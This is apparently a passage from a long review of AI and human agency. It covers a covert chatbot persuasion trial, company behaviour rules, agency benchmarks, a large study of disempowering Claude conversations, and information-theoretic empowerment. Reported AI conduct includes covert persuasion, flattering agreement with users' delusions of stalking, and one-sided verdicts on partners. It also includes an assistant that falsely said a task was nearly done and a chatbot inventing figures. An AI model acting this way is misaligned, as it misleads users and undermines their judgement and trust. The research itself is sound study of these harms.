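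Gopnik draws on 1970s experiments with babies. Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to infants' feet, and three-month-olds varied their kicks and watched how the mobile moved. In similar experiments, infants kept turning their heads to set off a display even after they had stopped looking at it except for quick glances to check that it still worked. They smiled when their own movements caused the effect but not when it happened independently. These babies seem to have enjoyed controlling the display more than watching it.

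Some support also comes from machine learning. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) describes artificial agents that learn a causal model, then explore by maximising empowerment within it, and use what they find to improve the model. Across six test environments, these agents learned causal structure better and needed less experience than agents trained with other causal methods.

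But understanding and control do not always rise together. Most drivers know that pressing the accelerator makes the car go faster but have little idea what happens in the engine, and they control the car as well as a mechanic would until it breaks down. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges part of this, noting that the simplest reinforcement learning agents need no internal model of their environment and that people's real actions are not always clean interventions. Understanding can also come without control. If Maria learned that the software had rejected her for her age, she would know the cause but be unable to change it, although she would at least stop wasting months on certificates.

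The formal measures can also miss the value of an explanation. Maria's empowerment over the screening decision is one bit whether or not anyone tells her the cause, because the measure does not depend on whether she knows which entry to complete. Her effective empowerment even falls when she learns which one it is. If she completes one entry at random, she succeeds one time in eight, and the mutual information between her choice and the result is about 0.54 bits. If she knows the right entry and always completes it, the mutual information is zero, as it was for the switch she always left up. Her probability of getting through describes her position much better, because it rises from one in eight to certainty.

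### Do people look for control?

Yiu and colleagues tested whether people recognise control and prefer it. In their first study, 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched three machines turn one star into another. Each machine had three slots. The first always made the same size of star, the second made a small, medium or large star depending on the slot, and the third made the three sizes at random. By the definition of empowerment, the second machine offers log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and the other two offer none.

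The researchers then added an extra-small slot to every machine and asked for a star smaller than any so far. The right answer was the new slot on the matching machine, and 46% of children and 81% of adults chose it. Yiu and colleagues put the chance level at 33%. Participants also had to make hats of three sizes, and children chose suitable slots 56% of the time and adults 87%.

Only the matching machine could reliably provide the right answers in these tasks, so the results show that people can recognise control when they need it. Asking which machine they would keep is a better test of whether they want control for its own sake. To make new things for work, 49% of children and 75% of adults chose the matching machine. To have more things to play with, 59% of adults chose it but only 31% of children did, and the children's choices were spread about evenly over the three machines. Children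 at play may care as much about surprise as about control.

A second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, used machines in which the slot controlled one feature of the star while another feature varied at random. When asked which machine they would keep to make things bigger, 73% of children and 80% of adults picked the one that controlled size. When asked about making things brighter, 71% of children and 88% of adults picked the one that controlled brightness. Most participants could therefore ignore a conspicuous variation they could not control.

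Dai and Gopnik, in *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2025), asked which kind of exploration is associated with the most learning. They scored people's choices by entropy (how evenly people spread their attempts over the possibilities), information gain (how much an attempt should teach them) and empowerment. In the first experiment, 40 adults had up to ten minutes to combine coloured objects in a virtual pot and work out a hidden rule, and then answered twelve questions about new combinations. All three scores helped to predict what people tried, but only empowerment predicted how well they did on the questions. An increase of one standard deviation in empowerment was associated with 41% higher odds of a correct answer.

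That result is weaker than it sounds, because the three scores together improved the prediction of accuracy only marginally (p = 0.084), and "information gain" in this experiment was a count of how new each attempt was. In the second experiment, another 40 adults tried to find out which features of an object set off a detector that did not always respond correctly. Dai and Gopnik could now calculate how much each test should reduce a person's uncertainty, and information gain did predict accuracy. Each standard deviation of information gain was associated with 66% higher odds of accuracy, and each standard deviation of empowerment with roughly double the odds. Entropy again did not predict accuracy. Participants chose their own tests, so better reasoners may simply have chosen better ones.

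Good exploration also depends on how much detail a person tries to keep track of. *What Is Worth Representing?* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) proposes "representational empowerment", which applies the same formula to a person's model of the world instead of to the world itself. The inputs are changes she could make to her model, the outputs are the models she would end up with, and the score is high if she can reliably reach many different ones. In practice, the paper compares models by the goals a person can achieve with them.

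In one experiment, 70 people worked out how a set of flasks affected one another, then used what they had learned to reach goals, such as bringing one flask to a certain weight. Before each test, participants chose to see the results on a scale of two, four or eight levels. The eight-level scale showed the most detail but was the noisiest, and four levels were enough for the goals. Participants chose the four-level scale 43% of the time, the eight-level scale 38% and the two-level scale 19%. Their use of the four-level scale rose from 35% to 46% over the tasks. Participants who used it more reached more goals (r = 0.24), while those who favoured the eight-level scale reached fewer (r = −0.29). But individual participants did not reliably do better in the tasks where they used the four-level scale more, so the scale itself may not have helped.

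Representational empowerment predicted people's choice of scale better than the alternatives did, while ordinary empowerment best predicted which flask and property they chose to change. If this carries over to explanations, Maria would gain little from a printout of every weight in the screening software. She needs enough detail to pick the right entry, and more detail could make that entry harder to find.

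### Influence a person cannot see

So far the hidden cause has been in the hospital's software, but hidden causes can also influence Maria's own decisions. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. An influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to understand her decision. Persuasion and coercion are more open, because someone who hears an argument or a threat usually knows what the other person is doing and can take it into account.

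Susser and colleagues treat deception as one form of manipulation, in which the manipulator plants a false belief. Their example is a man who wants his partner to clean the house and falsely tells her that her mother is coming to visit. Her decision to clean is rational given what she believes. Manipulation can also work without a falsehood. A shop can hurry a customer with a countdown clock, and a cafeteria can put the salad at eye level so that people take it without thinking. Susser and colleagues consider the cafeteria's placement plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified. They do not consider a nutrition label manipulative, because it helps people think.

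Some philosophers instead define manipulation as any influence that bypasses reason, or as pressure short of coercion. They point out that a guilt trip can be manipulative even if its target sees what is happening. Susser and colleagues answer that such cases are usually failed attempts at hiding, and that once the target knows about the influence, she can allow for it. But knowing about an influence is not always enough to resist it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict knows about his craving and gives in to it anyway, and a shopper can understand what a countdown clock is for and still feel hurried.

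Klenk and Hancock (2019) object to this account in *Autonomy and online manipulation*. They argue that a person can remain fully autonomous while someone manipulates her, so anyone who claims that a technology reduces autonomy needs evidence. Susser and colleagues hold that even well-meant manipulation does harm, because it leaves the person unable to understand her own behaviour. Christman's test gives Klenk and Hancock some support. A diner's new habit of eating more salad would pass the test if she learned what had caused it and didn't mind at all, though Maria's preference for the jobs on her paid-for shortlist probably would not.

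Applying these ideas to AI raises the problem of intention, since nobody set out to worry Maria when her assistant kept bringing up her debts. Carroll and colleagues, in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), therefore look at incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence Maria if changing her helps it score better on whatever its developers trained it to maximise. Researchers can check for this with a causal diagram that connects the system's actions, her state of mind and its score. Carroll and colleagues warn that systems able to influence people easily will often have such incentives, because their rewards usually depend in some way on what people do.

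*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) repeats the proposal that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect some objective. Under this proposal, intent does not require a humanlike mind. The test would distinguish an assistant that has learned to use Maria's debts from one that mentions them by chance. The paper accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can sometimes backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) puts more weight on the system's objective and defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. By that definition, an assistant could manipulate Maria using only accurate facts about her pension if it chose them to serve the hospital that employs her.

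### Covert and open persuasion compared

If people can defend themselves only against influence they notice, covert persuasion by AI ought to be especially powerful. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this outside the laboratory. The researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for another eight weeks.

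One group kept using the ordinary chatbot. A second group used a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. A third group used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

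| | Covert, eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for the change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

The one-point change could easily be due to chance. The effect on the broader attitude scale was barely statistically significant in the one-sided test that Velez and colleagues used.

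The two groups received very different amounts of persuasion, so the results don't show that hiding an argument makes it ten or twenty times weaker. The covert chatbot found an opening in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to encourage it. When the chatbot raised basic income, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert arguments moved the people who received them by 0.068 standard deviations, still about a fifth of the open effect. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments, but their views moved no further.

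A side experiment suggests that attention matters more than openness to persuasion. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had similar hidden instructions to present social media favourably, and for the rest it gave a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument about basic income, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but people seem quite open to hidden persuasion once they are properly discussing the subject.

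Hiding the argument did not work perfectly either. Users of the covert version rated the chatbot slightly more biased and more likely to be trying to persuade them, and were slightly less willing to keep using it. They also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. A company could try harder by training the model itself to persuade, which Velez and colleagues did not test. But they chose a topic on which few people have firm views, so the effect might be even smaller on a more divisive issue.

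How much an AI system influences people is therefore a separate question from whether it respects their autonomy. The open conversation changed far more minds, but the people in it could see that the chatbot was arguing with them and could dispute its claims. That openness counts in its favour only if the claims were true, since an open argument can plant false beliefs just as a hidden one can. The covert version changed hardly anyone's mind, yet many of its users would probably object if they found out what it had been doing. Evaluators would miss the biggest effects if they looked only for covert influence, but measuring only changes of opinion would lead them to penalise honest argument.

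Maria cannot find out alone whether her assistant is steering her, because she never sees what it would have told her under other instructions. Independent auditors are better placed to detect this. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in a chatbot's replies, so auditors could send the chatbot the same questions every month and check whether its answers become more political.

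## How autonomy is judged in AI models now in use

An auditor who checks whether an assistant's replies steer users needs a standard to judge them by. AI companies have written such standards for their own models, and the European Union has put one into law. Researchers have also begun to score models' replies and real users' conversations for their effect on autonomy.

### Company rules and EU law

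OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI announced the current version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* in October 2026 and arranged it around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains human agency as making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves.

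Suppose Maria tells an AI assistant that she wants to get better at writing application letters, then asks it for a finished one. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the assistant should briefly point out the conflict, without an unwanted lecture, and let her choose between receiving the finished letter and working on it together. It should also encourage her contact with other people where that fits her goals, and not replace her relationships.

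One example in the Spec closely resembles Frankfurt's conflict between a desire and a desire about that desire. A user once asked the model not to let her order sweets on impulse, and now asks it to order a lava cake. OpenAI considers it a violation to simply place the order, because that ignores her earlier request, or to flatly refuse, because that gives the earlier request too much weight. It wants the model to ask whether she means this as an exception or would rather wait a little before deciding.

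Under the general rule behind the example, the model may raise things a user could later regret, such as sending an angry email, but may not act on its own guess about what she would eventually decide. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and summarizes it as warning people and then letting them make their own mistakes. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. The agency rules are defaults, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that users and developers can change most defaults. Firmer limits take precedence over these defaults. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already ruled out using its models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy, and Mowshowitz found these "red lines" unchanged.

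In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to protect users' ability to reason for themselves, to offer balanced perspectives, and to avoid influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reason. Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is trying to influence someone. Under the constitution, relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse that reliance on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if she has said she wants to improve.

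Microsoft's draft code of September 2026 is mainly about people's control over AI systems. The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, independence and task completion, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a report by THE Journal. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

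Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether the system is meant to distort people's behaviour this way or only has that effect. Article 5 also bans systems that harmfully distort people's behaviour by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation.

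If Maria's assistant keeps bringing up her debts to hold her attention, it would break some of these rules but not necessarily others. It would fail Anthropic's disclosure test, since no one would be comfortable telling her the reason. It would also violate OpenAI's agency principle, because the reminders do not help her choose. It would not break the shutdown and control provisions of Microsoft's draft as long as the right people could still stop and correct it. Under Article 5, the reminders would be illegal only if they changed one of her decisions and did her significant harm, or were likely to, and a year of needless worry might not count as significant harm.

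### Can anyone test for compliance?

Rules about shutdown are the easiest to test, because a tester can order a model to stop and see if it does. The result is useful only if the model behaves the same way outside the test. 日本時事新聞 explains that the Model Spec therefore also requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation. A tester can check the lava cake rule in one short conversation. It is much harder to establish whether Maria would endorse her reliance on reflection, because no reply contains the answer. Applying Article 5 requires knowing what people would have decided without the system. An experiment like the one by Velez and colleagues can estimate that for a group but not for one user.

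*SpecEval* (2025) tested whether 16 models from six developers follow their own developers' written rules, covering more than a hundred statements about behaviour. A program generated prompts to test each statement, and the developer's own models judged the replies. Compliance differed by up to 20% across providers. A company cannot easily dispute a failure found by its own model, but that model may share the blind spots of the one it is grading. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

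HumanAgencyBench, a benchmark from 2025, applies one standard to every company's models. Language models write simulated requests from users, check that the requests are suitable, and score each assistant's replies against a rubric. The benchmark has six dimensions:

- asking clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous
- not trying to change the user's values
- correcting misinformation
- leaving important decisions to the user
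- encouraging learning
- keeping social boundaries, so that the assistant does not stand in for a friend or partner

Support for agency was low to moderate overall and varied widely between developers and dimensions. Anthropic's models did best on the whole, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that consistently asked clarifying questions. But Anthropic's models did worst at leaving users' values alone. Averaging the six scores hides this weakness, which many philosophers would consider the most serious. All of these models are now out of date, so the ranking is weak evidence about the models people use today.

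A higher score is not always better for the user either, and simulated users can't report what they wanted. An experienced user may know that her request is ambiguous and prefer a good guess to a question. A model that teaches at every opportunity could score well on encouraging learning while breaking OpenAI's rule against unwanted lectures.

### What counts as situational disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied real conversations instead. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Privacy rules restricted them to single transcripts, so they asked how well a person was doing within her situation and left aside how many options the situation gave her. A prisoner has few options but may still see his circumstances accurately and act on his own values. On their definition, a person is situationally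 disempowered to the extent that:

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate
2. her value judgements are not true to her own values
3. her actions do not fit her values

Sharma and colleagues illustrate disempowerment with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. She might know the facts but give in to subtle pressure to put economic needs first. Or she might know the facts and care about the forest but be too busy to write to the council, so she has the assistant draft a comment, which misstates her position. Sharma and colleagues count her as disempowered even in this last case, where she was able to write the comment herself, because their definition concerns what happens to a person, not what she is capable of.

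This definition differs from the formal measures, which capture a loss of control or power compared with some other situation. If Maria knew the truth about the job market, made judgments based on her own values and acted on them, she would not be situationally disempowered even if every hospital refused to hire her. The definition is closer to authenticity, but it also covers factual errors, which a person can make while being true to herself.

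A transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated *potential*. They compare an assistant to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient believes about her own health. This gives the doctor the potential to disempower her, and whether he does so depends on how well he serves what she considers her interests. The ratings run from none to severe:

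| Level | Beliefs about reality | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | The AI flatters the user or lets a small factual error pass | The user sometimes asks for its opinion but keeps the final say | The user asks for advice on minor decisions |
| Moderate | It supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | The user regularly asks it what is right or wrong | The user regularly hands over significant but isolated decisions |
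| Severe | It confirms delusions or makes up information | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to it | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

The first column mostly describes what the AI did, while the other two mostly describe the user. Maria could therefore get a severe rating for actions even if all the advice she received was excellent.

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors" that they expected to make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, reliance, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and ones where users showed malicious intent. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest.

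### How often it happens

Severe ratings were rare. The most common kind was severe potential to distort beliefs, in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Severe ratings for value judgements and actions were less common, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

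Moderate ratings were more common and depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating of some kind. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development. Because software development made up about 40% of Claude's use, the overall average understates how often these ratings occur in conversations about personal subjects such as marriage.

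When the AI distorted users' beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing too readily with what they already thought, especially about other people's thoughts and feelings. It seldom invented things. In one group of conversations, users described technical glitches and chance meetings, and the AI agreed that they were victims of coordinated stalking. Users often sought this agreement and built on it, so the claims tended to grow as the conversation went on.

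When the AI made value judgements, it typically judged someone's character, calling a partner toxic or narcissistic after hearing only one side. For actions, it most often wrote complete scripts. Some users had it write romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges, with instructions to wait three or four hours before sending the next one. Users rarely pushed back in either case.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent a partner or relative messages the AI wrote and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret and kept believing them, even after ending relationships or losing money. The researchers found no clear case of a distorted value judgement, but someone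 whose values had shifted might never notice or mention it.

Among conversations on which users submitted feedback, the share with moderate or severe ratings rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 around then, so the new models may partly explain the rise. Different kinds of people may also have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more and brought it more personal problems. The data cannot separate these explanations, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know which is right.

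### What the ratings miss

The figures for actual harm are probably too low. A user who regrets a message has little reason to return and tell the chatbot, and a user who never realises that she was misled can't report it. The figures for potential harm are probably too high, since they include people who asked for a great deal of advice and were better off for it. The true rate of harm probably lies between the two, which is a wide range.

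The classifier also makes mistakes. In some conversations that it flagged for treating the AI as a master, the user had actually told the AI to call *him* master. Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. All the conversations also came from one company's assistant, and that company's models judged them. Others could repeat the approach on different assistants, since the researchers published their prompts.

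Sharma and colleagues' method has a larger gap because it rates each conversation separately, so it cannot detect changes that build up across conversations. An assistant could gradually change Maria's values over a year without any one conversation being rated above "none". Sharma and colleagues argue that small distortions do build up, because people who act on them end up in situations that no longer reflect what they value.

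It also leaves out most skill loss. In their view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost nothing that matters for empowerment. Losing a skill counts only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to her, or to act on her values. Ines, the programmer, could forget how to write a loop without affecting her rating. If she could no longer tell whether a program leaked customers' addresses, that would arguably count, but a transcript probably wouldn't show it. The experiments on skill loss detected it only by taking the AI away.

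### Users who feel more capable

Users' own accounts of AI are often much more positive. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in spring 2025, using diaries, interviews, and visits to their homes and offices. The most common experience people reported was feeling better able to shape their lives. Beacock and colleagues sorted these gains into five kinds:

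- *instrumental*, such as fixing a door or writing emails faster
- *cognitive*, such as putting rough thoughts in order
- *affective*, or understanding and managing emotions
- *relational*, or getting on with other people
- *structural*, or dealing with institutions

Structural gains were the least common. In one such case, a father in Singapore learned enough about autism services to judge whether his son's clinicians were good.

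These gains mattered more to people than the AI's mistakes. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors, and it repeatedly told her it was nearly done. Ten hours before the meeting, it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it, partly because she believed it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult. A medical student whose chatbot had invented a figure in its investment advice said this hadn't reduced his trust in it because he had never trusted it.

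Many of the same people worried about what AI was doing to them. Travis, who used it for data analysis, caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb". Others feared becoming dependent on it. They also rarely felt they had more power over how AI would affect society, and one German participant said she could do nothing to stop it. Even so, they did not plan to use AI less.

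The study shows what keeps people using AI, but it is weak evidence that AI makes them more capable. Everyone in it was already a daily user, so it left out anyone who had tried a chatbot and given up. Several of the researchers work for Google, which sells a chatbot. Beacock and colleagues warn that a feeling of agency may not lead to real or lasting abilities. Charmaine, in Singapore, credited AI with her promotion and higher pay. She may be right, but she could not know how her career would have gone without it.

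People with the least stable lives, who had little money, few people to turn to, or several jobs at once, reported the largest gains. They also used AI for more sensitive matters and had more emotional conversations with it. They resemble the users who worried Sharma and colleagues, who found that both potential and actual disempowerment became more common as users' vulnerability increased. Both findings could be true, because someone with nobody else to ask has the most to gain from good advice but is also the least likely to be told when the advice is bad.

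### When users approve and raters do not

Sharma and colleagues compared their ratings with users' feedback. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. This was true for beliefs, value judgements and actions.

Developers train assistants partly on what people prefer. They often train a second model, called a preference model, to predict which of several replies people would like best, and then reward the assistant for replies that this model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues tested one preference model on artificial prompts. Its developers had explicitly trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower, and it did not reliably discourage such replies. Training an assistant on its scores would do little to stop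 it from telling people what they want to hear.

One response is that the users are right and the raters are wrong. Adults are entitled to ask for advice and take it, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the users' approval might reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Their scale may also be too strict about ordinary requests. A friend who honestly answers "was I wrong to shout at him?" is not taking over anyone's judgement, yet someone who regularly asked an AI such questions would get a moderate rating.

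How much a user's approval should count depends on what the rater objects to. If an assistant tells a man that his colleagues are spying on him, his thumbs-up is no evidence that they are. Most of the people who took on false beliefs were still satisfied with them, so asking them again later would not help much either. In such cases, the rater should check the facts and ignore the user's approval.

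The user's opinion matters more when an assistant acts on her behalf, but the timing of her rating is important. Someone who likes a break-up message when she reads it may feel differently once she has sent it and seen the reply. Developers could ask for a second rating a week or a month later, which would be better for training than an immediate one. It would still miss problems among people who have become used to how the assistant runs their affairs.

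Value judgements are the hardest to assess because a rater who sees only the transcript does not know what the user values. One of Beacock's participants credited AI with helping her leave an unfaithful boyfriend. Sharma's raters flagged conversations in which an AI called users' partners manipulative and told the users to leave. Some of those partners presumably were manipulative, and some of the users may later be very glad they got the advice.

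Christman's test is useful here because it concerns how a person reached her judgement, not whether an outsider agrees with it. Suppose an assistant tells Maria that her sister is treating her badly. An auditor could describe the same quarrel to the assistant from the sister's side. If the assistant then blamed Maria, it would be siding with whoever was typing, and Maria would probably think less of its verdict once she knew. If it gave much the same answer to both accounts, she would have better reason to stand by her judgement.

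A bad result should count against the assistant but should not be a reason to overrule the user. If an assistant refused to discuss Maria's sister because such conversations score badly, it would be replacing Maria's judgement with its developer's. It could instead point out that it has heard only one side and ask what she wants from the relationship. She might like that less at the time and give it fewer thumbs up, so a developer who wanted this behaviour would have to stop measuring success by immediate approval.

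## Empowerment in information theory

Researchers can calculate a person's empowerment from what would follow from each action the person could take. Unlike ratings of conversations, this doesn't require the opinion of a rater or user, but researchers must first make several choices that change the result. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed empowerment as a single measure of control for animals, people and robots. Sugar is useful to a bacterium, status to a chimpanzee and money to a person, partly because having more of it lets each of them do more things. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even if they have no bottle to open.

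Klyubin and colleagues treated a person's influence as a communication channel. In communication theory, a sender puts a signal into a line, noise may corrupt it, and the line's capacity is the most information it can carry. For empowerment, the signal is a sequence of actions, and the message that arrives is what the person senses afterwards. This approach accounts for two things that counting a person's actions would miss, which are that several actions can have the same result and that one action can have different results at different times.

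### The definition

Let Maria choose n actions in a row, Aⁿ = (A₁, …, Aₙ), and let S be what she senses after the last one. Her situation fixes the channel, p(s | aⁿ), which is the probability of each sensed state after each sequence of actions. It does not fix how often she picks each sequence, p(aⁿ). Empowerment is the mutual information she would get from the best possible choice of p(aⁿ):

Empowerment = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S) = max over p(aⁿ) of [H(S) − H(S | Aⁿ)]

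Variation from random noise counts in both entropies, so the subtraction removes it, as it did for the flickering light. Four small cases, each with a single action, show how this works. In all of them, choosing each option equally often gives the maximum.

| Maria's options | Entropy of outcomes | Entropy left once she knows her action | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, each with its own reliable result | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
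| Four, all with the same result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four, each leading to any of four results at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| Two, each giving the other's result 10% of the time | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |

In the last case, the remaining entropy is 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.469 bits. An error rate of only 10% therefore removes almost half of Maria's control, because she can't tell in advance which attempts will go wrong.

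When every action has a certain result, there is no uncertainty to subtract, and empowerment is log₂ of the number of different outcomes a person can reach. Doubling that number adds one bit. Salge and colleagues stress that the probabilities must describe what would happen if she set her actions independently. Otherwise, a light switched by a neighbour's timer could appear to be under her control.

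### Finding the maximum

Choosing each action equally often does not always maximize the mutual information between actions and outcomes. Suppose Maria can apply for a post, which gives her a 50% chance of getting it, or not apply, which gives her no chance. The mutual information is 0.311 bits if she applies half of the time, and rises to 0.322 bits if she applies 40% of the time.

The standard way to find this maximum is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972. It works by repeated adjustment:

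1. Give every action a starting probability, such as an equal share.
2. Work out how likely each outcome is overall: p(s) = Σ p(a) p(s | a).
3. Score each action by how much its outcomes differ from the overall pattern: d(a) = Σ p(s | a) log₂[p(s | a) / p(s)].
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average score, Σ p(a) d(a), stops rising. That average is the empowerment.

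| Round | Probability of applying | Score for applying | Score for not applying | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.208 | 0.415 | 0.311 |
| 2 | 0.464 | 0.244 | 0.381 | 0.317 |
| 3 | 0.441 | 0.271 | 0.359 | 0.320 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

Not applying starts with the higher score because its result is certain, so the algorithm raises its probability. As its result becomes more common, its score falls until the two scores are equal. Every action needs a starting probability above zero because the algorithm updates probabilities by multiplying them, so an action that starts at zero would stay there even if it were useful.

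If Maria wants the post, she should apply every time. The 40% application rate is used to calculate her empowerment, which measures how much she could make the outcome vary, and people rarely have that as their goal. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) separates the distribution that researchers use to calculate empowerment from the policy that a person or machine actually follows.

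### Control in use

Effective empowerment is calculated from the person's actual policy. It can never be higher than empowerment over the same actions and outcomes, because empowerment is the maximum over all distributions of actions, including the one her policy produces.

Maria's effective empowerment may be low because she has no options, or because she has many and knows exactly which one she wants. If an assistant talked her into always taking hospital jobs, her effective empowerment would fall but her empowerment would stay the same, since the other jobs would still be open to her. If it deleted the other employers' messages, both could fall. A true explanation can also lower her effective empowerment, as it did with the hospital software, so a fall in effective empowerment alone does not show that anyone has wronged her.

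The result changes if one does not know in advance what a person wants. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, simulated 50,000 random situations with eight actions and five possible outcomes. A simulated person wanted one randomly chosen outcome and always took the action most likely to bring it about. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, and her behaviour produced 0.497 bits, or 85% of it. For any single known goal, her action never varied and the figure would have been zero, so all 0.497 bits came from differences in what she would do for different goals.

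### Choices that change the answer

The most obvious choice in measuring empowerment is the time horizon. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv put a simulated agent on an endless grid, where it could stay put or move one cell in any of four directions. Its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells it can reach in n steps, 2n² + 2n + 1, which gives 2.32 bits for one step, 3.70 for two and 5.93 for five. In a maze of 100 cells, one-step empowerment ranged from 1 bit in a dead end to 2.32 bits in the open. With ten steps, the best-placed cell scored 6.41 bits because the agent could reach 85 cells from it. Given enough steps to reach every cell from anywhere, all positions, including dead ends, would score log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits.

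An assistant that writes Maria's applications may well raise her empowerment over the next week, but a calculation over five years would also have to include outages, price rises and the skills she may have lost by then.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. When Klyubin and colleagues added a box that the agent could push, its five-step empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because it could now control the box's position as well as its own. If the agent could not see the box, its empowerment stayed at 5.93 bits everywhere. By their definition, influence that a person never perceives does not count. For example, a neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any result, the neuron adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

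*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) instead defines empowerment over the true state of the world. If Maria's assistant hid the replies to her applications, she would lose empowerment by the 2005 definition but not necessarily by the 2026 one. The older definition seems better for judging influence on people, since someone who can't see what her actions do has little chance to correct them.

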